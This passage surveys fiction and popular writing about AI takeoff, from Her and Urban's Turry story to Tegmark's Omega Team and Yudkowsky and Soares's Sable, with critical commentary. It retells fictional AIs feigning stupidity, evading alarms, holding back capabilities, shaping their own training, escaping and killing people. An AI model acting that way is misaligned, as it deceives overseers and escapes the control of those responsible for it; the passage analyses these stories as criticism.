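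| *Transcendence* | $100–150 million | $103 million | 19% of 228 | C+ |
| *Her* | $23 million | About $48 million | 95% of 294 | B− |

The critics wrote mainly about love and the acting. Manohla Dargis of *The New York Times* called *Her* both "a brilliant conceptual gag and a deeply sincere romance". Peter Travers of *Rolling Stone* praised Johansson's voice, and Richard Corliss of *Time* wrote about Phoenix's portrayal of a mourning heart coming alive. Todd McCarthy of *The Hollywood Reporter* was disappointed that the ending was more conventional than the rest. He seems to have been judging the romance, because the ending may be conventional for a love affair but is hardly so for a story in which thousands of minds outgrow humanity and leave the material world.

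The economist Robin Hanson complained on his blog that *Her* was like a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg makes a hole in the ship and the passengers enjoy the fresh air. He argued that a society that could sell human-level minds to consumers would also put them to work, which would change the whole economy. His objection is strong, because Theodore's employer still pays him to write letters that Samantha could compose by the million, even though she edits his letters into a book and finds a publisher. Ray Kurzweil, reviewing the film in 2014, expected systems like Samantha by 2029 but doubted that they would leave people behind, because he thought people would enhance themselves with the same technology.

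More recent admirers have mostly valued the first half of the film, in which Samantha is an assistant who sorts e-mail. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, scored famous stories on how well they matched the way companies developed AI. *Her* tied with Ken Liu's short story "The Perfect Match" for the best depiction of a consumer assistant. In a retrospective for *Wired*, Kate Knibbs noted the film's optimism about human-level AI and thought that real chatbots made it look more fantastical.

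### Sam Altman's one-word post

In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, and one of them, called Sky, reminded some users of Johansson's voice as the assistant in the film. On 13 May 2024 the company used Sky to demonstrate GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation with hardly any delay, laugh and change its tone on request. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her" on X.

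A week later Johansson published a statement saying that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and had told her that people would find her voice comforting. She had declined for personal reasons. Two days before the demonstration he contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider, but OpenAI released the system before they had spoken. She was shocked and angry to hear a voice so like hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference, and she took Altman's post to mean that the likeness was deliberate. Her lawyers wrote twice to ask exactly how the company had made the voice. OpenAI then withdrew Sky, reluctantly by her account.

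OpenAI denied imitating Johansson. It said that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whose name it withheld to protect her privacy. Altman said the company had cast this actress before anyone approached Johansson, and apologised for not communicating better. *The Washington Post* examined documents and recordings from the casting, which supported OpenAI's dates. The actress's agent told the newspaper that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film.

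Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may well have hired an actress who happened to sound like Johansson, and Altman may still have wanted the public to make the comparison, which his post practically invited. Either way, he was promoting a product by naming a film in which every customer loses that product, so the association works only for people who remember the warm voice in Theodore's ear but not why it goes silent.

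### The robot uprising

In the films most people associate with the subject, the machines attack or enslave people. Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* series, turns on humanity and sends robots to hunt down the survivors. The machines of *The Matrix* imprison people and use their bodies to generate electricity. Eden complains that, because of films like these, "singularity" is now generally used to mean a story in which the human race struggles against an army of hostile robots.

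He had two objections to this. First, nearly all careful writers on the subject reject the uprising, because it assumes that human traits such as aggression will somehow appear in a machine unprompted. They worry instead about an indifferent AI that does harm in pursuit of some goal to which people are irrelevant. Second, the films damage the debate. Critics attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted a scientific hypothesis, and some have even attributed film plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from them. Scientists contribute to this when they explain their ideas through films, and Eden cites the article by Hawking and his colleagues as an example.

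Eden's evidence comes from press articles and published disputes, not surveys of film audiences, so it shows that some writers confused the two things but not how many viewers did. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) make a different complaint about the same pictures. They want researchers to stop claiming on weak evidence that AI models have human-like intelligence, and they say the media's robots that threaten mankind are one of the influences that make the public ready to believe such claims. Killer robots might therefore lead some people to dismiss the danger and others to overestimate what AI models can do.

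None of these three films depicts an uprising in Eden's sense. Colossus comes closest, since the computer seizes power and kills people, but it kills to enforce an instruction. Will Caster heals the sick, and Samantha is kind throughout. None of the three is indifferent to people, though. Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, Will acts for his wife's sake, and Samantha loves 642 people, including Theodore. A two-hour drama needs a character the hero can talk to, and a machine with no interest in the hero fills that role poorly. Film-makers who avoid making machines hateful have mostly made them loving instead, which may mislead audiences about as much.

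### Pantheon and the films of 2025 and 2026

The animated series *Pantheon* (2022 to 2023) had more time than a film and followed a takeoff from beginning to end over sixteen episodes. Craig Silverstein created it from short stories by Ken Liu. Maddie Kim, a bullied teenager, starts getting emoji messages from her dead father, whom a technology company has secretly uploaded. As in *Transcendence*, a family's grief draws the audience in, but here the uploads have owners who put them to work, and governments soon want them as weapons. The uploads can speed themselves up enormously, but doing so wears them out sooner, which for many episodes limits their growth in a way viewers can understand. The second season adds an AI that is not a copy of anybody. The finale jumps ahead by decades and then by far longer, until Maddie herself has become a mind that can simulate whole worlds, and she wants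 to find her family in them. Stross had also used the distance between parents and children to show how far a takeoff had gone. AMC dropped *Pantheon* after the second season had been made, and that season first appeared on Amazon in Australia and New Zealand.

Cinema has been slower to try anything similar. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one country after another. A map shows its control spreading, but it is already as intelligent as the plot requires when the film begins. Tom Cruise's team defeats it by trapping it on a storage device. Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) is set before takeoff, with a man from the future recruiting the customers of a Los Angeles diner to stop a dangerous AI before it exists. Short films made for YouTube have shown more of the takeoff itself,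 on budgets that would not have paid for the computers in *Colossus*. Control Data Corporation lent that production $4.8 million worth of equipment, more than twice what the film cost to make.

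## Kurzweil's Molly and Tim Urban's Wait But Why

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Tim Urban, a blogger, both wrote about superintelligence as non-fiction, and both started from the idea that technological progress is accelerating. Kurzweil interrupts his chapters to talk with a fictional woman called Molly. Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present, and later tells a story in which a handwriting machine kills everyone. Both writers mix these fictional passages with real surveys and forecasts, so readers can easily mistake a storytelling choice for a finding.

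### Molly in 2004 and 2104

Kurzweil argues that technological change is exponential, but people expect it to continue at its recent pace. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress instead of a hundred. Urban reports another version, a thousand times the progress of the twentieth century. The two figures agree if Kurzweil is counting in years of progress at the pace of 2000, because he estimates that the whole twentieth century amounted to only twenty years at that pace.

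Kurzweil always includes dialogues in his books. In a letter introducing one such dialogue, *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he said he likes conversations because they are easy to follow. Molly was already his companion in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) she speaks from both 2004 and 2104, alongside George from 2048, an environmentalist called Bill, Sigmund Freud and Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker. The reviewer who lists this cast in *Singularity Review* found Kurzweil's definitions of the singularity vague and thought the "playful exchanges" helped.

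In one exchange, which a university course page reproduces as *Dialog from Chapter 7 of "The Singularity is Near"*, Ray wonders why he is conscious of being this particular person, who read Tom Swift Jr. books as a child, and not the singer Alanis Morissette. Freud asks whether he would like to be Alanis Morissette. The Molly of 2004 tells him, "Because, silly, that's who you are." Charles Darwin calls the question a tautology, then suggests that people create who they are. The Molly of 2104 agrees from experience. She is no longer biological and, when in the mood, can merge her thought patterns with somebody else's into one identity, which she finds profound. The Molly of 2004 replies that people in her primitive time do that too, and call it falling in love.

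The dialogue lets Kurzweil ask whether Molly in 2104 is still the same person as Molly in 2004, and whether she misses anything, while a chart would show only two points on a line. The joke about love makes merging sound less alarming, but it also hides the fact that lovers remain two people who can quarrel and part. Nobody asks the later Molly whether she and her partner can separate again, whether the idea of merging frightened her at first, or whether a mind that can become anyone gets bored.

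The other exchange is flirtatious, and the rock band Our Lady Peace used it in a song whose words appear in Readdork's *She builds her own satellite*. Ray tells Molly she looks amazing, and she answers that he says so every time they meet. He explains that she looks twenty again, only more beautiful than at the start of the book. Unlike a graph of life expectancy, the exchange raises the question of what courtship is like when a woman can grow younger between chapters.

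Molly is partly a foil, with lines such as "I'm all ears" and "What is your point?" that keep Ray talking. But she also teases him and gets the last word, and he never answers his own question, which he admits sounds meaningless. Readers never see her choose whether to change, because one Molly has not yet changed and the other already has. The two Mollys also chat as equals, and the Molly of 2104 is easy to imagine because she talks like the Molly of 2004. Yet on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that people would multiply their intelligence many millions of times by 2045 and that this was very hard to imagine.

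### The man from 1750

Urban (2015) published *The AI Revolution* in two parts on his blog Wait But Why, the first on 22 January 2015 and the second later that month. He badly wanted Kurzweil to be right, but he spent much of the essay on the dangers. By his count, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* covers them in about 20 of its more than 700 pages.

Urban opens with a figure standing on a graph just before the line shoots upwards, and asks what it feels like to stand there. He then removes everything to the figure's right, because nobody can see the future, and the spot feels "pretty normal". The drawing shows how people could live at the start of an intelligence explosion without noticing. But it is misleading, because an ordinary exponential curve has no fixed point where it turns upwards. The bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes, so someone in 1750 could have drawn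 the same picture of their own time. Only a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking can have a point ahead where it becomes vertical.

Urban then imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and showing him motorways, recorded music and a telephone, described as a "magical wizard rectangle". He suggests the man might actually die of shock. In the version that Gizmodo Australia republished, the man then tries the experiment on others.

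| Traveller's own time | Taken to | Years apart | Dies of shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2015 | 265 | Perhaps |
| 1500 | 1750 | 250 | No |
| 12,000 BC | 1750 | About 13,750 | Probably |
| 24,000 BC | 12,000 BC | 12,000 | No |
| Before fire and language | 12,000 BC | More than 100,000 | Probably |

Urban calls the number of years a time traveller must jump forward to die of shock a Die Progress Unit. It has shrunk from over 100,000 years to about 13,750 and then to 265, and he thinks the next one might take only a couple of decades. Three gaps are too few to support this estimate. The gap shrank by a factor of about seven the first time and about fifty the second, so the next would be roughly 36 years or five, depending on which reduction is repeated.

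The unit also measures surprise, which depends on what the host chooses to show. Urban leaves out the bread, marriages and lawsuits that a man from 1750 would recognise. The unit also covers the achievements of whole civilisations, so it provides little evidence about whether one machine could improve itself. Urban adds Kurzweil's qualification that progress comes in S-shaped waves, each starting slowly, speeding up and levelling off. Urban thought 2008 to 2015 had been rather quiet. The qualification makes the theory harder to test, since a slow decade counts as a pause between waves and a fast one as confirmation.

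### A staircase without measurements

In the second part of his Wait But Why series (2015), Urban draws animals on a staircase of intelligence, with people only a little above chimpanzees. A chimp can become familiar with a skyscraper but can never grasp that people built it. A machine two steps above people would surpass them by as much as they surpass chimps, and it could do things people would never understand, even if it tried to explain them. A machine climbing the staircase might take years to get from the chimp's step to the next, but only hours per step once it is two above people. Ten steps above people, it might climb four steps every second.

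The staircase illustrates what Vinge called strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from ours in kind and not just in speed. Urban makes the same distinction, and notes that the AI in *Her* is mainly faster than humans. He admits in a footnote that he did not use numerical data to place the animals. The drawing implies that intelligence is a single quantity, that many steps lie above ours, and that each step is easier to climb than the last. The third assumption is the weak point in Good's argument. Urban mentions doubters who think each step gets exponentially harder, but he does not illustrate their view.

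Urban's numbers have the same fault. In the first part, a machine reaches the level of a four-year-old and produces a unified theory of physics within the hour. Ninety minutes later, it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban says we have no word for an IQ of 12,952. Psychologists define IQ by comparing people with one another, usually with 15 points to a standard deviation, so a score of 12,952, about 857 standard deviations above the average, is meaningless.

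Urban's own evidence favours a slower transition to superintelligence. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, asked hundreds of AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answer gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Urban reports this fairly and estimates a twenty-year gap. He also says that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do and that anyone who claims otherwise doesn't understand the word, but he later tells a story about what one does.

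### Turry

Robotica, a start-up with fifteen employees, has a machine called Turry that writes cards in a handwritten style. The engineers want it to write "We love our customers. ~Robotica" so well that people think a person wrote the card. Turry writes a note, photographs it and compares the photograph with thousands of samples. Its one goal is to write and test as many notes as quickly as it can, and to keep improving. It finds a way to scan its photographs three times faster, and its conversation gets so good that the engineers enjoy talking to it.

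When the engineers ask Turry what would help, it asks for a large library of slang. The quickest source is the internet, but the company's rules forbid connecting any self-learning AI to it. Because competitors are close behind and Turry seems far below human level, the engineers connect it anyway for an hour. A month later they smell something odd and start coughing. Within an hour over 99 per cent of humanity is dead. Within a year, mile-high stacks of paper cover the Earth, and every sheet carries a note thanking Robotica's customers.

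Urban then retells the story as an essayist. In the first version, readers know only what the engineers know, so the deaths come without warning. In the second, he explains that Turry was pretending to be stupid, had predicted how the engineers would discuss its request, and used its hour online to trick people into making self-replicating nanobots, which later released a poison gas. Most stages of this plan come from Bostrom's book. Telling the ending first is a clever answer to Campbell's objection, because readers who have seen a plan succeed are less inclined to ask how it could. Later authors included similar stories in books.

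Urban's story about an AI called Turry shows better than most films how a misaligned AI could kill people without hating them. Turry has reason to kill people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms. Urban compares this killing to killing a lettuce for a salad. He also asks readers to picture a guinea pig with a tarantula's mind, and then a tarantula far smarter than they are, which would still be a spider.

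Urban warns against attributing human traits to machines, but he calls Turry, the AI in his story, "she" and has it plot like a human criminal. He assumes that programmers can write a goal as one sentence and that the goal will survive every upgrade. He also chose a takeoff much faster than most of the experts he cites thought likely.

The nanobots that Turry uses to kill people are also doubtful, because nobody has built one that copies itself like this. The arithmetic is sound: quadrillions of nanobots would put a few on each of the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, and reaching thousands per square millimetre would take about 29 more doublings, or 48 minutes at the 100 seconds per copy that Urban gives elsewhere. Eric Drexler, who coined the phrase "gray goo" for runaway nanobots, told Urban in an e-mail that this scare story belonged with the zombies: "The idea itself eats brains."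 Urban published the e-mail but kept the nanobots in his story.

The most believable person in the essay is Urban. At first he finds films about evil robots silly, but after weeks of reading he becomes frightened. Near the end he wants humanity to take as long as it needs. Then he thinks about not dying, and how annoying it would be if somebody cured death just after he died. His wavering makes the temptation to hurry easier to understand than any of his charts.

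### Shares, endorsements and changed minds

The best early figure for readership comes from Ryan, who reported 22,000 social media shares for the first part when announcing the second on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ryan guessed that the first part had hundreds of thousands of views and expected it to become the usual popular introduction to AI risk. In *Wait But Why*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, Guan (2015) recommended it as a "perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later recorded Urban's first part as an audio reading.

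Knowledge at Wharton names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of the blog, in a report on a talk in which Urban made George Washington his traveller. Being fans of the blog doesn't mean they endorse this essay. In *Tim Urban on Superintelligence, Mars, Fermi Paradox*, Joe Lonsdale goes further and credits Urban's 2015 predictions with shaping the way many builders thought about the future, though Lonsdale is an investor and a friend of Urban's.

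A reader on Product Hunt wrote that the essay completely changed their view of the future. They read more about the subject and then made a shorter version, because the original was 23,532 words long. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quoted the staircase and called the piece "mind-blowing". These accounts show that the essay changed some people's views, but not that it changed their careers, and people it left unmoved had little reason to write about it.

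### "The Idea That Eats Smart People"

The main reply in a similar style came from Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, whose talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 used pictures, jokes and animals as Urban had. Cegłowski was answering Bostrom's book, but many of his objections also apply to Urban, who had borrowed so much from it.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk, opens in 1945, when physicists asked whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Cegłowski then sets out six premises that he thinks Bostrom needs:

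1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, without any special quantum effects.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some perhaps far cleverer than ours.
4. Computers can still get much smaller and faster.
5. An electronic mind would work and redesign itself at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

He presents the early premises generously. Evolution produced the cheetah but could not produce a motorcycle without first producing people, so there may also be minds that evolution could not produce on its own. Nobody knows whether the cleverest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. His slide on what follows from accepting all six premises is headed "RAAAAAAR!"

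He complained that intelligent people find this chain persuasive for the wrong reasons, namely that it flatters them, promises enormous stakes and resembles a religion. He also thought it did practical harm. MetaFilter's *Roko's Basilisk* (2016) quotes his closing argument that the technology industry has built a powerful system of social control and left it to people distracted by "a crazy idea". He hoped his listeners would leave "a little dumber" and better able to resist it.

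### MIRI's answer

In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, published Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It paraphrases 22 of Cegłowski's arguments, half about AI itself and half about the people who worry about it, and answers each.

Cegłowski objected that the case for danger depends on vague words that change meaning between steps. Gray agreed that this is true of much "low-grade futurism" but knew of no example in Bostrom. Urban's writing does contain such a shift. He says that power comes with intelligence, and soon describes the machine with the meaningless IQ as an "omnipotent God" able to position every atom. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic, notes that Bostrom never claims that intelligence can produce omnipotence. Cegłowski's objection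 is therefore fair against Urban's popular version but weaker against Bostrom's original argument.

The next two objections involve animals. Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat but could not make one do what he wanted, and in the 1930s emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army. Gray answered that software with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in its carrier, and that people are easier to persuade than cats because they act on reasons and wages. He is right that the software would not need a body. On the emus, he pointed out that people fought rats with clubs and then with traps, poison and birth control, so repeated encounters favour the cleverer side. That supports a gradual loss of control better than it supports the Turry story, in which the AI wins its first encounter by perfectly predicting what several people will say.

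Cegłowski doubted that an industry unable to build a secure webcam could solve ethics at the first attempt. Gray accepted this pessimism and replied that nobody should try. Gray instead proposed a research programme to build systems that have limited tasks and that people can correct, though it may not succeed.

Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*, to suggest that a clever machine might lack ambition. Gray thought that unlikely by default, because maximising is easier to specify than laziness and companies profit from systems that do more. The commercial point is good, but the example still shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition, which is close to Bostrom's view that any goal can accompany any level of intelligence.

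Cegłowski argued that the AI systems of 2016 were fairly simple mathematical objects that improved mainly with more data, and so seemed unlikely to improve themselves. Gray replied that preparation makes sense even if the danger is distant, and added in brackets that the claim might be false anyway. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) repeats the objection almost word for word and answers it much as Gray did. That answer is a reasonable argument for starting research early, but it doesn't defend a sudden takeoff. Cegłowski's premise also described only the AI of 2016, so it could not settle what later systems would do.

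Gray made a better case that a machine could improve itself at all. People cannot operate on the part of their brain that does neurosurgery, but a program can install a faster method of calculation and restart. Chiang's compiler example suggests that such a gain may come only once. Responding to Cegłowski's comparison with childhood, which takes years of contact with the world, Gray wrongly claimed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had probably played about as many training games as Lee. It had played millions against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. Gray's medical example is sounder. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years sees 100,000, roughly as many as Britain's health service sees in 3.6 hours. A year of its records therefore covers about fifty thousand years of one doctor's experience, though a machine could learn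 only from what the staff wrote down.

Cegłowski's remaining point about AI, which Chiang later made too, was that a lone genius achieves little. Gray pictured a rack of computers as several villages of Einsteins, each immediately passing on what it learns. This is a good answer to the objection if people can copy such machines cheaply.

Cegłowski also objected that believers become grandiose, want to be heroes and treat other people as pawns. Gray replied that one could say much the same about people who were right. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, listeners could have dismissed him as a megalomaniac. Gray considers an argument useful if it is more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Most of Cegłowski's jokes about religion fail this test. The Turry story fails it too, because readers would find it just as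 frightening if fast takeoffs were impossible. Cegłowski was therefore right to be suspicious of the idea's appeal, though that appeal does not make it false.

Neither man had evidence on whether worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Gray expected concern about one danger to spread to others, while Cegłowski expected it to distract from them.

Gray ended with five beliefs and said that giving up any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

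- Power can grow without benevolence.
- More computing ability brings more power.
- Self-improvement can feed on itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than years.
- Companies have strong reasons to build autonomous systems that maximise whatever goal they get.
- A problem-solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it.

The third is bold, but it is still much slower than Urban's version. If a machine can be 170,000 times as intelligent as a human, reaching that level from human intelligence takes a little over 17 doublings. Urban's machine would have to double its intelligence about every five minutes to finish in ninety minutes. At one doubling a week, the same increase would take four months, and someone at Robotica might notice the change in that time and question it.

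## Stories inside books of argument, from the Omega Team to Sable

Like Urban, other writers have put stories inside their arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had already done so in a 2008 blog post. The physicist Max Tegmark opened a 2017 book with a story, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devoted one of the three parts of their 2025 book to another. Unlike most novelists, these writers state the moral alongside the story and expect readers to judge the story by it.

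In *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they include a story. "Stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot", they write, and they see value in imagining concretely how the future might go. An argument may convince a reader that a much cleverer mind would find some way to win, but the conclusion may still feel unreal if the reader can't picture how. A story supplies an example. The danger is that the reader then judges the whole argument by that example.

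### Humanity as the fast mind

Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called MIRI in 2000. Collier recalls in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky's aim at the time was to build a superintelligence, not to prevent one. By 2008 he had changed his mind, and in *That Alien Message* he put readers in the position of a superintelligence.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record each brightening or dimming as a bit. After a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits the changes stop, and people find that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two main theories remain, one of which treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, with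 some of the objects slightly moved, and the rival theory fails. The physicists have to revise their equations after the third grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky's moral here is that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He agrees with people who had told him that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can learn, but points out that the limit is high. One bit can at best be expected to halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen bits could single out one in a million.

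When the story resumes, the grids turn out to be frames of a film, and after some millennia people can make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock". These creatures, who are not very bright, are running our universe on a computer, and humanity is their AI. Humanity pretends to be stupid, talks the creatures into giving it internet access, and sends their laboratories instructions for building tiny machines. This takes three of the creatures' days, or half a billion human years.

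The ratio is therefore about 61 billion to one, and the rest of the timetable follows from it.

| For the aliens | For humanity |
|---|---|
| 5 thousandths of a second, from one frame to the next | 10 years |
| 1 second | About 1,900 years |
| 5 minutes, to work out the network protocols | About 580,000 years |
| 9 minutes, before they explain how to reply | A million years |
| 30 minutes, to learn their psychology and get online | About 3.5 million years |
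| 3 days, from first contact to escape | 500 million years |

Vinge's prisoner thought only a million times as fast as the jailers. The story's ratio is more extreme than its plot needs, because people spend most of the half-billion years waiting. By the time they can reply, nearly everyone is in frozen sleep and a crew of nine runs the Earth. In half a billion years, the crew would live a combined 4.5 billion years, which the world's present population does in under seven months. The hardest science in the escape, working out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins fold, takes "a century or so", which would be about 53 minutes for the aliens at Vinge's ratio.

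Yudkowsky avoids Campbell's objection by making his superintelligence out of people. The characters in *That Alien Message* think only what a clever human could think, given time, so the story is about what Vinge called weak superhumanity. It also has no intelligence explosion, because Yudkowsky has the hardware melt whenever anybody tries to build a powerful AI. He explains that he couldn't otherwise keep people in the story for seventy years.

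The change of sides makes the story persuasive. A reader who would be horrified by an AI that fooled its makers ends up rooting for one. But Yudkowsky doesn't have to argue for the motive, because readers assume that humans would want some control of their own once they learned that powerful and stupid creatures controlled their universe. Whether an AI would want the same is a separate question, which he took up elsewhere.

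Two early commenters did not see the lesson right away. One spent half the story wondering what the point was, and the other asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI. People still kept returning to the story. LessWrong members held a contest called "An Alien Message" in 2022, someone investigated the claim about the falling apple in 2023, and an animated version came out in 2024.

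### The Omegas' weekend

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* begins with "The Tale of the Omega Team", most of which appears in Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are researchers inside a large company, chosen by its chief executive for idealism as well as talent. Their colleagues think they are harmless dreamers. They have made their AI, Prometheus, especially good at programming other AI systems, because they believe Good's 1965 argument and intend to act on it. They keep the project secret for fear that a government will steal the code, and they go ahead because they think somebody less idealistic would otherwise do it first.

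They launch at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are on a company retreat. Prometheus starts out slightly worse than they are at designing AI but vastly faster. It finishes its second version by ten o'clock and its fifth, which beats all their benchmarks, by two in the afternoon. In the evening they put the tenth to work. Tegmark describes the intelligence explosion itself in about a paragraph, then writes mostly about money and power.

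The Omegas first make money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small jobs such as transcribing a recording. Every dollar they spend on renting Amazon's computers earns them more than two dollars there, and customers pay after about eight hours. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day, so a team that started with $18,000 on Friday evening would be making a million dollars a day by Sunday evening. The Omegas level off at that amount to avoid attracting notice.

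The Omegas consider making computer games next, but their security specialist objects that a game needs full access to the player's machine and nobody could be sure what Prometheus had hidden in the code. Prometheus has no internet connection, and the Omegas run its programs inside a simulated computer they call Pandora's Box. For each transcription job, the box takes in one sound file, returns one text file, and then wipes its memory. Films seem safer. The Omegas watch the first one, an animated comedy, and some of them cry at the end. Tegmark describes none of its scenes. Like Chiang with Greco's poem, he uses an audience's reaction to convey the quality of work he can't produce.

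The Omegas sell further episodes at 49 cents each through a media company with imaginary studios in places few journalists would visit. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and $100 million a day within three. Prometheus then designs better computers and many other inventions, including a battery, a solar panel and a cancer drug. Scientists develop these from reports they think come from colleagues at another site. Within a year the Omegas also own news channels, which carry no advertising, lose money on purpose and become the most trusted in the world.

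After about two years, the Omegas start using that trust. They calm old conflicts and promote seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, open borders and socially responsible companies. Six of them weaken governments. A charitable Alliance takes over schools, health care and building works, and eventually acts as a world government. The poorest half of humanity had been earning about 4 per cent of the world's income, so the Omegas could double those earnings with another 4 per cent.

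### Cheering for a coup

Someone told only the bare facts would call this a conspiracy, because a secret group bribes officials, deceives its employees, picks the candidates in other countries' elections and overthrows the governments that hold out. Tegmark says halfway through that the aim is "taking over the world". But by then the reader has followed the Omegas through a weekend and seen them act carefully, and later sees war and poverty recede. In the story's opinion polls, most voters say life is getting better. The losers are media owners, arms manufacturers and financiers. Tegmark mentions once that ordinary savers also lose, as their pension funds shrink.

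He does this deliberately. At the end he asks whether something like this could happen and whether readers would want it to, and readers who have been cheering have to explain why. Films about robot uprisings don't raise the second question, since viewers don't want Skynet to win. The tale also shows a different danger, because the AI does what its owners ask throughout. Its obedience lets a small group with good intentions take control of the world, and a group with bad intentions could have used it just as easily.

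The tale is less convincing about why the Omegas remain in charge. They classify films and text as carrying no risk of a breakout. Yet their own films and courses change the politics of whole continents, and Prometheus wrote the growth plan, the engineers' reports and the blueprints of the data centres. An AI that can persuade the world through its films could presumably persuade the Omegas, who watch them too. Tegmark doesn't expect the arrangement to last, though people who read only the prelude will miss this. He returns to the Omegas in his fourth chapter, according to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, and Impett reports in *Prometheus Wired* that he insists Prometheus would eventually break out.

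*Life 3.0* became a New York Times bestseller, according to the host of the podcast Ask A Biologist. Impett, writing in *New Left Review*, called the opening an "Asimov-esque tale" whose plausibility Tegmark asks readers to judge. Thompson (2023), in *AGI achieved internally*, reprinted much of the opening with OpenAI or Google DeepMind in place of the Omegas and a future GPT-7 in place of Prometheus. Thompson had to change little besides these names, perhaps because Tegmark left his characters unnamed. The Omegas are a team, a chief executive and a security specialist, and it is hard to remember any of them as a person.

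### Sable's sixteen hours

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international ban. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic.

Sable performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic sets it to work on difficult mathematical problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 processors, each producing a hundred units of thought a second. If each unit is worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all, according to a passage from the book that the YouTube channel AI in Context collected for its 2026 video about it.

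The comparison makes Sable sound like a single mind that has been thinking for fourteen thousand years. Divided among its two hundred thousand processors, that total gives each about a month of one person's thinking. Two hundred thousand people working for a month would be formidable, but some large companies already employ more than that. Sable's advantage therefore depends heavily on its processors sharing memories and discoveries as they go. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likens this sharing to brains rather than to people talking, but this assumes that a method nobody has built would work that way.

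Galvanic has trained Sable not to think about escaping and has tested its alarms on earlier models. But during the night Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it is effectively thinking in a new language, and the alarm that should go off does not. Sable solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Sable also arranges its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the habits it wants to keep.

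Copies of Sable later escape, collect money, computers and human helpers, and cause a pandemic. People respond by giving AI more computing power to search for cures and letting it run more and more of the economy. Sable delays making itself into a full superintelligence because it isn't sure it could control its successor, a reluctance that Good had half-jokingly foreseen. The delay also helps the authors, because for most of the story they are writing about a mind that is clever but still comprehensible. When Sable finally becomes a full superintelligence, it no longer needs people, and they die.

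### "Plausible and easy to write"

*Resources for Part II* begins by saying that the scenario "isn't a prediction". *Why did you pick this setup?* says the authors chose the opening "Because it's plausible and easy to write", and lists other ways to begin. AI might improve through a breakthrough in memory or lifelong learning, hit a wall for years until somebody found a better algorithm, or improve gradually without any breakthrough. They set the story soon only because the near future takes less inventing.

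Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stand behind some parts of their other explanations more firmly than others. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists these explanations by question.

| Part of the story | How Yudkowsky and Soares describe it |
|---|---|
| The new training method | One opening among several |
| Galvanic's precautions | There to give Sable a challenge |
| Galvanic's lapses | Partly a matter of realism |
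| Only one AI as capable as Sable | Partly a matter of realism |
| Sable's odd preferences | An example of how AI comes to want things nobody intended |
| The slow spread after the escape | Deliberately slow and easy to follow |
| The ending | Their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible |

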